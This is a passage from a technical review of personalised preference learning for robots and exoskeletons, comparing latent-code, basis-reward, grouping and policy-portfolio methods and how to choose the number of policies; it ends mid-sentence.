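where KL measures how far the estimated distribution of z is from a standard bell curve, and β sets how much that matters. The KL term pulls users about whom little is known towards the middle, much like the 12 extra labels in the toy model.

A single policy then takes z as an additional input. Training uses codes drawn at random from the bell curve, which prepares the policy for new users. When a new user answers a few questions, the first network calculates their code, and the policy adapts without retraining.

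Kim and colleagues describe VPL as a method for language models, but Poddar and colleagues had also tested it on simulated robots, with the same implicit Q-learning that PREC uses. In maze tests with two or ten possible goals, each user wanted the robot to reach one of them. VPL reached the right goal about as often as a policy that knew it, while a single model settled on the wrong one. Choosing informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance. However, the simulated users fell into a few distinct types, for example according to which of five places they wanted a bowl in. A few group policies could have served them too, so these tests don't show how VPL compares with grouping.

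With little data, the code can stop working. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026), neither of whom worked on PREC, found that VPL sometimes trains a reward network that makes no use of z. It then predicts the same reward for everybody. They detect this by reversing all of a user's answers. The code should change a great deal, and in working models its average changes sign, but in failed ones it stays the same. On the same simple data about favourite pets, VPL worked with a language model of 3 billion parameters and failed with one of 8 billion, which was powerful enough to fit the answers without the code. Their remedy adds a penalty during training,

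(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) / 2

where μ is the average code for the real answers and μ′ the one for the reversed answers. The penalty is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are opposite.

A robot maker could run this check on good/bad labels by changing every "good" to "bad" and every "bad" to "good". Kim and colleagues report no such check for their rebuilt VPL. They attribute its lower welfare to having too few labels to determine each user's code. That is plausible, but welfare would also be lower if the code had failed in a way that better training could fix.

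### Weights on shared rewards

A simpler way to adapt a model is to learn several basis rewards that all users share and weight them separately for each user, as in Park and colleagues' shared description of behaviour. The basis rewards are fixed after training, so the maker only has to fit the weights for a new user.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on language models in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. Their scripted users each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length, and the model had to learn useful features from comparisons. With 32 basis rewards and 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, it predicted about 70% of their choices. Fitting new weights to features from an ordinary single model did no better than the single model itself. Training that ignores who gave each answer apparently loses some of the information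 needed to tell users apart. PREC's encoder is also trained without information about who likes what, though its reward heads are small networks that can combine features in more complicated ways.

Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's error on the training data can be from its error on the whole population. For N users with m labels each, its main term is proportional to

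√((A/m + B) / N)

where A is how much the error varies from one label to the next for the same user, and B is how much the average error varies between users. Asking the same people more questions reduces only A/m. Take 1,500 labels, with A and B both equal to 1. If 30 users give 50 labels each, the expression is 0.18, and if 300 users give 5 each, it is 0.06. That favours asking many people a few questions each, which suits a model with shared basis rewards. It is awkward for grouping, because five labels are rarely enough to sort a user reliably.

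The most serious omission from PREC's comparison is a method with basis rewards. Each scripted user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of three qualities, with weights that add up to 1, so three good basis rewards would need only two free numbers per user. That is about as favourable a case for basis rewards as one could design. Real people may not weigh qualities so neatly, and with few labels the weights would still be uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for fitting each user's weights in isolation and treating them as exact. The toy model again suggests pulling uncertain weights towards the population average.

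### Robots that take weights as an input

A personal reward is of little use if the maker has to train a new policy for every user. Recent work on robots avoids this by training a single policy that takes the weights as an input. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so for a humanoid robot in *PCHC*. The policy combines five small networks, and the weights determine how much each one contributes. For getting up after a fall, the user divides a weight of 1 between saving energy and resisting disturbances. The simulated results were:

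| Weight on energy | Weight on resisting disturbances | Average energy, whole test (J) | Average energy, fall recovery (J) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 463 | 743 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 | 747 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 518 | 787 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 | 808 | 92% |
| 0 | 1 | 666 | 790 | 97% |

A conventional policy with fixed weights succeeded 69% of the time and used 550 J over the whole test. With equal weights, the adjustable policy succeeded more often and used less energy, so flexibility didn't reduce performance in this task. The researchers also ran the policy on a physical humanoid.

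In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained one policy to drive a simulated car, with adjustable weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. Raising the weight on speed increased the average speed, and raising the weight on comfort made the ride smoother. The rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road had a fixed weight, which seems a sensible precaution for any device that can hurt someone.

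In both studies, engineers wrote a formula for every quality, and the researchers chose the weights. Neither shows that a robot can find the right weights from a few dozen labels from real users. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) is closer to that problem. Its method uses one person's rankings of robot motions to learn their preferences over features that come from data. The paper also studies how people experience the teaching.

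A shared network can also lack the capacity to serve many different users. *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy* (2025) stores many people's preferences in one network and gives each person a key that unlocks their own. Performance held steady up to about 16 users, then declined gradually as the number grew to 512, while simpler networks deteriorated much faster. In a study with 12 people, a physical robot assembled sandwiches in each person's preferred order. Unrelated keys are a hard case because the network can't use one user's key to learn about another user. Weights and codes should scale better when similar users have similar ones.

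### Telling the robot in words

Users could also say what they want. General-purpose robot models already take written instructions along with camera images. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on *LIBERO-PeRM*, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm has to do a task in a preferred way. For example, it might have to put down a mug with the handle facing outward.

Without extra training, the models mostly did the task and ignored the preference. The strongest, π0.5, completed all the tasks that came with a preference about technique but averaged only 25% for satisfying those preferences. Each successful run could score 0, ¼, ¾ or 1. After training on demonstrations of the preferences, π0.5 scored 82% for satisfaction overall, but 28% in unfamiliar room layouts.

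*TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026) requires far fewer written labels. It trains a network to place every demonstration on a line, with the distance between two demonstrations proportional to the difference in their motion. The policy takes a position z on that line as an input. Only the two ends have descriptions, such as "very loosely" and "firmly" for folding a T-shirt. When a user asks for a slightly looser fold, a language model picks a new z, and the policy carries it out.

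They tested this on a simulated arm wiping a table and a physical arm folding a T-shirt with a person. The method came closer to the requested style than models that learned directly from written labels, unless those models had labels for every style. It also responded properly to repeated requests for a looser fold, while the conventional model soon stopped changing. However, all the requests came from another language model, and each task had only one dimension of style.

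Shankar and colleagues found that giving feedback in words takes users little time, but exoskeleton wearers may not know what to ask for. A wearer can easily say that walking feels wrong without knowing that the device pushes 3% of a stride too late.

### One model, many behaviours

A group policy responds to each situation in one fixed way. A policy that also takes a code, weights or a sentence as input can respond in a continuous range of ways, even though the maker ships only one network. Whether this counts as one policy or thousands depends on whether a regulator will approve a range of behaviours.

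The humanoid results show why testing only the ends of the weight range may not be enough. The success rate rose steadily from one end to the other, so tests at the two ends would have bounded it. But the energy used in fall recovery peaked at 808 J with weights of 0.25 and 0.75, higher than at either end. Three qualities with weights in steps of 0.1 already give 66 combinations to test. Codes are harder to check, because they are drawn from a bell curve, which has no ends, and the policy gets little practice with rare ones. Requests written as sentences are also hard to check, because users can ask for almost anything.

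When a user likes a group policy, the maker gets evidence about the policy every other member of the group uses. With an adjustable policy, the evidence is mainly about that user's own weights and perhaps similar weights.

A maker could keep the statistical advantage of a shared model without offering every possible setting. It could use everyone's labels to learn basis rewards, estimate each user's weights, and give each user the closest of five tested settings. In the toy model, rounding to five settings adds about 0.003 to the squared error, which is small compared with the estimation error of 0.045 at 10 labels but larger than the 0.002 at 500. Kim and colleagues didn't test this combination. Comparing it with PREC, with the same number of policies to validate, would show whether PREC's way of learning groups is better than personalising first and limiting the choices afterwards. The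 test would also need real people and a physical robot.

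## Choosing the number of groups

The comparisons so far took K, the number of groups, as given. Kim and colleagues, who leave the choice to the maker, test two, three and five groups. A maker can try to discover the number of groups if wearers fall into a few distinct kinds. But if their tastes vary gradually, there is no true number to find, and the maker has to decide how coarse a fit it will accept.

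### User types in assembly work

In robotics, the idea that people fall into a few types goes back largely to *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014). In its experiment, eighteen people worked with a robot arm on a task where the person places screws in three positions and the robot drills them. To show the robot what they wanted, people first swapped roles with it, drilling while the robot placed the screws. Each person gave three demonstrations, 54 in all.

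Nikolaidis and colleagues describe each type of person by a table of probabilities for the next action, given the last one. After the first screw is in place, for example, one type might nearly always drill it and another might wait for the next screw. An EM procedure assigns each demonstration to the table that makes it most probable, then recalculates the tables. To choose the number of types, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

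BIC = ln L − (P / 2) × ln n

where L is the likelihood of all the demonstrations, P the number of free probabilities in the tables, and n the number of demonstrations. More types can always fit the data better, so the second term sets a price on each one. If the job has seven actions (three placements, three drillings and waiting), an extra table has 42 free probabilities and costs 84 points of log-likelihood. It has to make the average demonstration 4.7 times as probable to be worth adding.

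The researchers tried two to ten types, with 20 random starting points for each number, and two types worked best. "Safe" people wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and "efficient" people wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was in place. An expert who didn't know the algorithm also found these two types, and the algorithm's assignments matched the expert's 96.5% of the time.

The expert's agreement makes it likely that the two types are real. But the search started at two types, so it could not have found that one was enough. A job with three screws also gives people few ways to differ. In a second task, six people refinished the two sides of a box that a robot held for them, and the algorithm divided the people by whether they started on the left or the right, which were the only two possible orders.

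In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) chose a task with far more freedom. Eighteen people built an IKEA bookcase with 17 parts and 32 connections, in any order they chose. There are more than 24! (about 6 × 10²³) possible orders, yet 14 of the 18 people made all the connections between boards consecutively.

The researchers counted how many changes it takes to turn one person's sequence into another's, and merged the most similar people step by step. They chose the number of groups with the highest Calinski–Harabasz index. People fell into three groups based on the order of the main stages. Those who attached all the shelves in one stretch split further into people who attached every shelf on one side before the other and people who finished each shelf before starting the next. When the researchers compared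 individual connections instead of stages, they found only two groups, each with a lot of variety.

The number of groups depended on how finely the researchers described the work. To decide which description was most useful, they used each one to predict which part a new person would need next. Predictions were correct 69.3% of the time with groups based on individual connections, 79.6% with groups based on stages, and 82.0% when stages were combined with the details of each stage. At least four of the 18 people fitted no group, and predictions for them were worse.

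In a simpler online version of the job, 20 players had only one common order of stages and two ways of attaching shelves, so real people can form a single group. Predicting the next part still helped. In a second experiment, the 52 players who completed every trial took 17% less time with assistance than without it.

These tasks made groups likely because a worker has to choose between separate options (one screw or another, boards or shelves). An exoskeleton's push, by contrast, can come at any moment in the stride.

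### Groups can disappear as the robot improves

The number of groups can also depend on the behaviour that users judge. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) simulated 150 users of a one-legged hopping robot, of whom 110 wanted it to run forward and 40 wanted it to jump high. All 150 compared the same pairs of recordings.

The method computes the covariance matrix of users' answers and uses its leading eigenvector to give each user a weight. Users who usually side with the majority get large positive weights, users who answer at random get weights near zero, and users who regularly side against the majority get negative weights. The method then fits one or more bell curves to the weights, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose how many.

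After 25,000 training steps, BIC selected two groups. After 100,000 steps, it selected one, although the users' preferences hadn't changed. The early robot hadn't learned to both run and jump well, and recordings with more running tended to have slightly less jumping. In the later recordings, good running and good jumping went together, so users who wanted running and users who wanted jumping chose the same recordings.

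A maker should collect labels on recordings that contain real trade-offs. If the recordings that are better in one respect are also better in the others, the labels will hide differences between users. The maker should also improve its single policy before paying to validate a second, since some disagreement may only be about clumsy motion. The camps might return if the robot reached a point where jumping higher meant running more slowly. Chhan and colleagues looked at only two stages of training, so they can't show whether this happens.

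Their method requires every user to judge every pair, which exoskeleton wearers can't do. It could also misclassify a careless user as a member of a minority when the preferences of the majority and minority are only weakly opposed, because careless users and minority members would both have weights near zero.

### Tastes in assistance look continuous

The best human data on exoskeletons don't show separate groups, but they come from very few people. The treadmill study by Schäfer and colleagues has the favourite timings of only 11 people, which is too few to show whether there are gaps between groups. Even a large sample might not show them clearly, because two equally large groups whose preferences each follow a bell curve produce two separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

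Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, studied how one person's preferences change with the device's operating conditions. Their model assumes that preferences change gradually, so it shares answers between similar conditions. They tested it on existing preference data from nine healthy adults with ankle and elbow exoskeletons. With a budget of five trials, it matched the performance that separate models for each condition would reach with an estimated eight trials for the ankle and six for the elbow. Its advantage over pooling the data varied. In simulations where preferences changed abruptly between conditions, sharing made the results worse.

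This evidence is about conditions rather than differences between people, but it suggests that preferences for assistance are often a matter of degree and that a wearer might belong to different groups in different conditions.

Nemlekar and colleagues cite several studies that sort car drivers into styles by how their vehicles move. Those styles describe how people drive, which may not be how they want a car to drive them.

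For settings such as timing, strength and speed, a maker should probably assume that users' preferences vary continuously until it finds distinct groups in its own data. Distinct groups are more likely where users choose between separate options.

### Why a good clustering score doesn't prove that groups exist

A maker can't rely on the usual scores to decide this question. Neither the silhouette score nor the Calinski–Harabasz index is defined for K = 1. The silhouette score needs a neighbouring group for comparison, and the Calinski–Harabasz index divides by K − 1:

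CH = (B / (K − 1)) / (W / (n − K))

where B is the spread between groups, W the spread within them, and n the number of users.

Both scores can also look good when there are no groups. Imagine 30 users whose ideal settings are evenly spaced along a line. Cutting the line in the middle gives a silhouette score of 0.60, not far below the 0.64 that PREC averaged with two groups. (PREC's scripted users vary in two dimensions, which usually makes a high score harder to reach.) The Calinski–Harabasz index keeps rising as the groups get smaller:

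| Groups | Users in each | Calinski–Harabasz index |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 84 |
| 3 | 10 | 109 |
| 5 | 6 | 154 |
| 10 | 3 | 248 |
| 15 | 2 | 320 |

A maker who trusted this index would end up with fifteen pairs.

The scores for PREC are no more decisive. Kim and colleagues apparently used the same scripted users for all four robots, so the best number of groups ought to be the same each time. The Calinski–Harabasz index and the silhouette score give these answers:

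| Robot | CH, K = 2 | CH, K = 3 | CH, K = 5 | Best K by CH | Best K by silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 296 | 259 | 243 | 2 | 2 |
| Ant | 492 | 479 | 515 | 5 | 2 |
| Hopper | 400 | 492 | 476 | 3 | 3 |
| Walker2d | 437 | 414 | 301 | 2 | 2 |

The answers differ partly because PREC sorts users better on some robots than on others. They also don't match the welfare results, in which three or five groups did best on every robot, so compact groups don't necessarily serve users best.

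BIC is better in one respect, since it can choose a single group if the search includes K = 1. But if preferences are continuous, it will tend to choose more groups as data accumulate, because a finer division eventually improves the fit to the labels by more than the penalty for adding groups.

A more direct test is to simulate users who don't fall into groups but whose preferences have the same average and spread as the real users'. The maker then runs its whole grouping procedure on both sets. If K groups fit the real users no better than the simulated ones, the data are not evidence that there are K types of people.

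### When K is only a resolution

Groups can still be useful if users don't fall into distinct types. Foot length varies continuously, but shoes come in sizes because shops can't stock every length. Similarly, when preferences are continuous, the number of groups, K, determines how finely the maker divides the range.

Suppose that users' ideal settings are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the maker offers K evenly spaced settings. The average distance from a user's ideal to the nearest setting is then 1/(4K). Adding a second setting reduces this distance from 0.25 to 0.125, but adding a tenth setting reduces it by only 0.003. Estimation error limits K further. With few labels, the best K grows only with the cube root of the number of labels.

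Ivanov and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Personalized Reinforcement Learning with a Budget of Policies*, study this problem without assuming that types exist. K is a budget, which the maker sets according to how many policies it can afford to have assessed. Their goal is to choose K policies, and a policy g(i) for each user i, that maximise

sum over users of V(i, g(i))

where V(i, k) is the total reward that user i would get from policy k. This is utilitarian welfare multiplied by the number of users.

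Trying every assignment is hopeless even for small problems. With 25 users and three policies, there are 3²⁵ of them, about 847 billion. Ivanov and Ben-Porat therefore alternate between two steps:

1. Each user moves to the policy that currently earns them the most reward.
2. Each policy trains a little more on the summed rewards of its own users.

This method, unlike PREC, assigns users to the policy whose motion they like best, which is closer to what a maker wants. The comparison takes little compute in simulation because the robot's motion doesn't depend on who is judging it, so one simulated step gives a reward for every user. The algorithm keeps a running average of V for every user and policy, in which each new run counts for 5%. A second version replaces firm assignments with probabilities and trains them together with the policies.

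Neither step can lower total welfare if each policy trains to its optimum, so the procedure converges to a local maximum. As with PREC, a different starting point may lead to a better maximum. The method also assumes that the maker knows each user's reward function. With real users, the maker would first have to learn those functions from labels, which would introduce errors.

### A task where three policies are enough

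The simplest test uses a grid of 25 tiles, with one user per tile. The robot leaves its starting tile, collects resources, and returns. If it visits a user's tile, that user gets 100 points minus the number of steps in the whole trip.

With a policy for every user, the best possible average is 93.6. This corresponds to a start in the middle of one edge, where the average tile is 3.2 steps away and a round trip takes 6.4. A single policy has to visit all 25 tiles, which takes at least 26 steps, so it can earn at most 74. The results in between come from the experiments:

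| Policies | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74 at best |
| 3 | Above 85 |
| 10 | Above 90 |
| 25 | 93.6 at best |

Two extra policies add at least 11 points, but increasing the number from ten to 25 adds less than 3.6. With three policies, the robot divides the map into regions and makes a shorter tour of each.

Ivanov and Ben-Porat also tested an older approach, which trains one policy for everybody, groups users by the rewards they get from it, and then trains a policy for each group. On the grid, this barely improved on a single policy, whatever the value of K. The single policy visited every tile, so all users got the same reward and couldn't be grouped by it. The well-trained hopper had the same problem, because its behaviour suited all users equally and so didn't show how they differed.

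### A task where ten policies are too few

A few policies are enough on the grid because a poor match reduces a user's welfare only slightly. Even with one policy for all, users get 79% of the best possible welfare. A poor match reduces welfare much more in the second test, which uses the same four simulated robots that Kim and colleagues used.

Each of 100 or 1,000 users wants the robot to move at a particular speed, which the researchers drew at random from a range between 0 and b. At each step, user i's reward is

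1 − min(1, 20 × |vᵢ − v| / b)

where vᵢ is the speed the user wants and v is the robot's actual speed. The researchers scale the total so that a perfect run earns 100 points. For HalfCheetah, b is 4. A user who wants a speed of 2.0 gets full reward at 2.0, half at 2.1, and nothing at 2.2 or above. In general, the reward vanishes once the robot is off by one-twentieth of the range.

One policy can therefore please only the users within one-twentieth of the range on either side of its speed, a tenth of them all if they are evenly spread. Those users get half the full reward on average, so each policy adds 5 points to average welfare. This continues up to ten policies, which cover the whole range and earn 50 points. After that, the policies' ranges overlap, and the best possible average is

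100 × (1 − 5/K)

which gives 90 points for 50 policies. These limits hold even if the robot could reach any speed instantly. (Randomly drawn users bunch up in places, so a few policies can earn somewhat more than this.)

The same calculation works for any tolerance w, where w is the distance at which satisfaction reaches zero, as a fraction of the range. With K groups, the highest possible average satisfaction is 100Kw if K is at most 1/(2w), and 100 × (1 − 1/(4Kw)) if K is larger.

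| Policies | Satisfaction reaches zero at the far end of the range (w = 1) | Halfway along (w = 0.5) | One-twentieth along (w = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 88 | 75 | 10 |
| 3 | 92 | 83 | 15 |
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 25 |
| 10 | 98 | 95 | 50 |
| 50 | 99.5 | 99 | 90 |

To reach 90 points, the maker needs 2.5/w policies: three in the first case, five in the second and fifty in the third. The number needed depends mainly on how quickly satisfaction falls off, and much less on the number of users.

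In the speed task, Ivanov and Ben-Porat's algorithms did clearly better than random groups on all four robots, and better than the older clustering approach on all but Ant. With five policies on HalfCheetah, the algorithms divided the range of speeds into intervals of similar size, as expected with continuous preferences. Ivanov and Ben-Porat conclude that even a few policies can offer meaningful personalisation. That is fair for the grid, but with five policies in the speed task, about half the users get no reward.

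It is unclear which case an exoskeleton resembles. In Schäfer and colleagues' study, small shifts in timing did not significantly change energy use, which suggests that the tolerance is wide for effort. It could be narrower for comfort. A maker can measure the tolerance fairly easily by moving the setting away from a wearer's favourite in steps and asking at each one whether the walk is still good.

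### Portfolios that cover every possible user

Average welfare can be high while some users get nothing. A stricter approach looks for a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a good one for every possible user. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for this called PALM. The paper develops PALM for language models, but the mathematics applies to any policies that trade off several rewards.

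The maker starts with d reward functions, such as one each for speed, stability and saved effort. User preferences are weights w that add up to 1, and the value of a policy π for a user is

J_w(π) = w₁r₁(π) + … + w_d r_d(π) − f(π)

where f is an optional penalty for departing from a starting policy. Let opt(w) be the highest value that any policy could achieve for weights w. A set of policies is an (ε, δ)-approximate portfolio if, for every possible w, it contains a policy with

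J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) × opt(w) − δ

For example, if ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, no user loses more than 10% by choosing from the portfolio instead of having a personal policy.

PALM builds the portfolio in three stages. It begins with a grid of weights fine enough that every user is close to some point on it. PALM spaces the points by ratio, so they are closer together where a weight is small, down to a minimum size below which differences hardly matter. If the points were evenly spaced 0.1 apart, a user with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 might get the policy for 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the importance of the second reward.

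Training a policy for every grid point would take a lot of computation, so the second stage trains only where existing policies might not be good enough. The maker doesn't know opt(w) before training, but it is a convex function of the weights. So between two points for which the maker has trained the best policies, opt(w) can't be higher than the straight line joining its values at those points.

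Suppose policy A is the best for weights (1, 0) and has rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, while policy B is the best for (0, 1) and has rewards of 0.4 and 0.8. At (0.5, 0.5), the line gives an upper limit of 0.85, but A and B each have a value of only 0.6. The gap is 29%, so PALM trains a policy C for that point. If C has rewards of 0.75 and 0.7, its value there is 0.725. At (0.75, 0.25), the upper limit is then 0.8125 and A has a value of 0.75, which is within 8% of the limit. At (0.25, 0.75), the limit is 0.7625 and C has a value of 0.7125, which is within 7%. With a tolerance of 10%, the three policies cover all five points, so PALM doesn't train any more policies.

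The last stage removes redundant policies. PALM repeatedly keeps the policy that covers the most grid points not yet covered, until none are left.

### What the guarantee costs

PALM's two main parameters are a relative tolerance μ and an additive tolerance α. Kim, Moondra and colleagues prove that the finished portfolio has ε of at most 2μ and δ of at most 3dαR + 2μF, where R is the largest total reward that any policy can earn across all d functions, and F is the largest possible penalty. The number of policies is at most

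d × (2 + (6/μ) × ln(1/α))^(d − 1)

For three rewards, with μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this comes to

3 × (2 + 60 × 4.605)² ≈ 232,000

The limit is 557 for two rewards and about 86 million for four. The formula overestimates the count, since counting the grid points directly for three rewards gives about 61,000. But no maker could validate that many policies either.

Even then, the guarantee isn't strong. If there is no penalty and the three rewards can add up to 2, δ can be as large as 0.18. A user whose ideal policy would be worth 0.9 could get only 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.18, or 0.54.

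In the experiments, portfolios of three to six language models were enough. The researchers compared each portfolio with the best policy for each of 20 to 200 test weights and recorded the largest relative loss:

| Policies | Mathematics (2 rewards) | Safety (2 rewards) | Assistant (3 rewards) | HelpSteer (4 rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 44.5% | | |
| 2 | 2.5% | 5.4% | | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
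| 4 | | 0.04% | 3.4% | 10.7% |
| 5 | | | 0.02% | 6.8% |
| 6 | | | 0.00% | |

At the largest size in each task, portfolios with evenly spaced weights had losses of 1.0 to 14.6%, and those with randomly drawn weights had losses of 6.4 to 53.2%. Both did worse than PALM in every task. PALM needed extra training, which is worthwhile for a maker whose main expense is validation. It obtained 14 policies to end up with six for the assistant task, and trained 11 or 12 to keep five for HelpSteer.

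These results don't follow from the theorem. The researchers used much coarser grids than the guarantee requires, and tuned the search and the pruning separately without enforcing all of its conditions. For the six-policy portfolio, the grid's relative tolerance was 0.6, so the guaranteed share of opt(w) is at most 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for this portfolio, although the measured loss was zero.

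The theorem covers the worst case, in which every grid point needs its own policy, but in practice many weights lead to the same behaviour. In the safety task, a model asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun gave almost the same answer with weights of (0.5, 0.5) as with (0, 1). The middle policy PALM selected, with weights of (0.70, 0.30), gave a clearly different answer. A robot maker that spaced its policies' weights evenly could therefore pay to validate the same behaviour twice.

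Rewards also tend to rise and fall together. HelpSteer has 19 reward functions, and the researchers used four that overlapped little. When they tested the same portfolios on users who cared about all 19, the losses grew only moderately. An exoskeleton maker with a long list of qualities may find that a few account for most of the disagreement.

PALM has not yet been used to choose policies for a robot. It needs a reward function for each quality before it can account for how users weigh those qualities, so a robot maker would have to write the functions or learn them as basis rewards. It also covers every possible combination of weights, including those that no user has. If all wearers care at least somewhat about stability, the maker can leave out the part of the grid where stability has no weight.

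### From a curve to a decision

A maker can choose K, the number of groups, without first settling whether types of user exist. It can train reward models and policies for each K from 1 (the single model) up to the most it could afford, and plot welfare against K. Every K should use the same encoder and labels.

The curve must come from users whose labels were not used to form the groups. More groups nearly always fit the training users better, even if the extra groups reflect only mistaken labels. With 30 users, the maker could train on 24, test on the other six, and repeat with a different six until everyone has been tested. The maker uses half of each test user's labels to place them in a group and the other half to check the predictions. This is enough to rule out clearly bad values of K. For the remaining values, test users should try the policies themselves, because a reward model that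 predicts labels well can still produce bad motion.

EM should also be run from several starting points for each K, because it can get stuck in a local optimum. Nikolaidis and colleagues used 20. The maker should keep the start that best fits the training labels. Choosing the one with the highest welfare among test users would make the result look better than it is. If users change groups from one start to the next while welfare stays the same, the boundaries between groups are probably arbitrary, which does no harm if K only sets how finely users are divided.

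Small gains in satisfaction may be noise. Suppose adding a group changes the satisfaction of 30 test users, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the average change is 0.1/√30, or 0.018, so an average gain of less than about 0.036 could easily be due to chance.

The remaining step is to compare each gain with the cost of validating another policy. The example below uses the middle column of the tolerance table, where average satisfaction is 100 − 50/K. It assumes that one point of satisfaction is worth $10 per user to the maker, in sales or avoided returns, and that each additional policy costs $500,000 to validate.

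| Policies | Average satisfaction | Gain from the last policy | Worth with 1,000 users | Worth with 10,000 users | Worth with 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0 | 25.0 | $250,000 | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| 3 | 83.3 | 8.3 | $83,000 | $833,000 | $8.3 million |
| 4 | 87.5 | 4.2 | $42,000 | $417,000 | $4.2 million |
| 10 | 95.0 | 0.56 | $5,600 | $56,000 | $556,000 |
| 11 | 95.5 | 0.45 | $4,500 | $45,000 | $455,000 |

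With 1,000 users, the maker should stay with one policy. With 10,000 it should stop at three, and with 100,000 at ten. Ten times as many users justify only about three times as many policies because each new policy adds less benefit than the one before.

Stopping at the first policy that isn't worth its cost works only if the gains shrink steadily, which they don't always do. In PALM's assistant task, a fourth policy reduced the largest loss from 3.5% to 3.4%, which hardly seems worth validating, but a fifth reduced it to 0.02%. In the speed task, each of the first ten policies adds the same 5 points, so if one is worth its cost, all ten are. It is safer to calculate total value minus total cost for every K on the curve and choose the K with the highest result.

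## Finding the users a group serves badly

A maker who chooses the number of groups by average satisfaction can leave some users with a robot that suits them badly. A larger group may absorb people with a rare preference, other people have preferences far from their group's center, and it is hard to train a policy for some people's rewards. These problems need different remedies, so the maker has to find out which users are unhappy and why.

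### Rare preferences

In the leaky update that Kim and colleagues use, every reward head learns from all users, but outsiders' labels count only 0.05 each. If 30 users give equal numbers of labels, the outsiders' share of the training weight for a group of g users is

0.05 × (30 − g) / (g + 0.05 × (30 − g))

| Users in the group | Members' weight | Outsiders' weight | Outsiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
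| 15 | 15 | 0.75 | 5% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.35 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |

A lone dissenter therefore has less influence on their own reward head than the other 29 users combined. If this wearer likes high-stepping walks and everyone else labels them bad, the head fits the labels best with p = 1/2.45, or 0.41. It then gives those walks a negative score, and the policy learns to avoid them even though its only user likes them. With three such wearers, p is 0.69 and the score is positive. In a larger population, outsiders outweigh the members of any group with less than about 4.8% of users, which is 476 people out of 10,000.

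The leak is meant to stop a head with very few users from memorising their labels. Removing it lowered the mean satisfaction of the worst-off users on all four robots, so the leak seems to help badly served users overall, even if it works against a user who disagrees with everyone else.

A maker could keep the leak while sorting users and reduce it when training the final heads. Limiting outsiders to 10% of the weight would require a leak of 0.012 for the group of three and 0.004 for the lone user. Kim and colleagues didn't test this, and with so few labels the heads might overfit again.

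More often, a lone dissenter won't get a head at all. With three heads for 30 users, splitting a large group usually improves the fit more than serving one person, so the dissenter joins whichever group fits least badly. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that this kind of error has a minimum. If a subgroup makes up a share η of the people behind a shared reward model, the distance between the model's parameters and the subgroup's own is at least

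ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where ε measures how unusual the subgroup's choices are and D limits the size of the features. The minimum is 1.8 times as high for a subgroup of 10% as for one of 50%, and more labels of the same mix don't lower it. In a test with film reviews, most people wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. The language model trained on a single reward wrote very positive text and ignored length.

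Asking more questions could reveal a rare preference, but a system designed for the average user may not benefit from asking them. In the mathematical model of *When to Ask a Question* (2026), each question carries a penalty. Once the minority is small enough, the best policy on average is to ask nothing and treat everyone as part of the majority.

### The edge of a group

When preferences are evenly spread, a user on the boundary between two of K groups is 1/(2K) of the range from the nearest setting, which is twice the average user's distance.

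How much this matters depends on the user's tolerance. With five settings, a user on the boundary between two groups gets a setting that is a tenth of the range away from their ideal. If satisfaction falls to zero at a distance of half the range, that user still gets 80 points out of 100, compared with an average of 90. In the speed task of Ivanov and Ben-Porat, satisfaction falls to zero at a twentieth of the range, so the same user gets nothing. Switching groups doesn't help, because the other group's policy is just as far from the user's ideal.

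### Rewards that are hard to train for

A user can be in the middle of a group, with a reward model that predicts their labels well, and still get a bad policy. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how bad that policy can be. Kim and Choi, who both also worked on PREC, trained a reward model for each of 12 or 100 scripted users of two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Each user wanted a particular speed, and in some tests also a particular energy use or height. Every reward model correctly predicted at least 90% of the error-free comparisons held back from training.

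Conventional training, which started every user's policy from the same random policy, did best for users who wanted low speeds. For a HalfCheetah user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and stayed there when the researchers increased training from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps. Kim and Choi cite earlier work showing that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still give nearly equal rewards around the starting policy, which leaves training with little signal for improving it.

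Their method, CurriPO, uses policies trained for easy users as starting points for harder ones:

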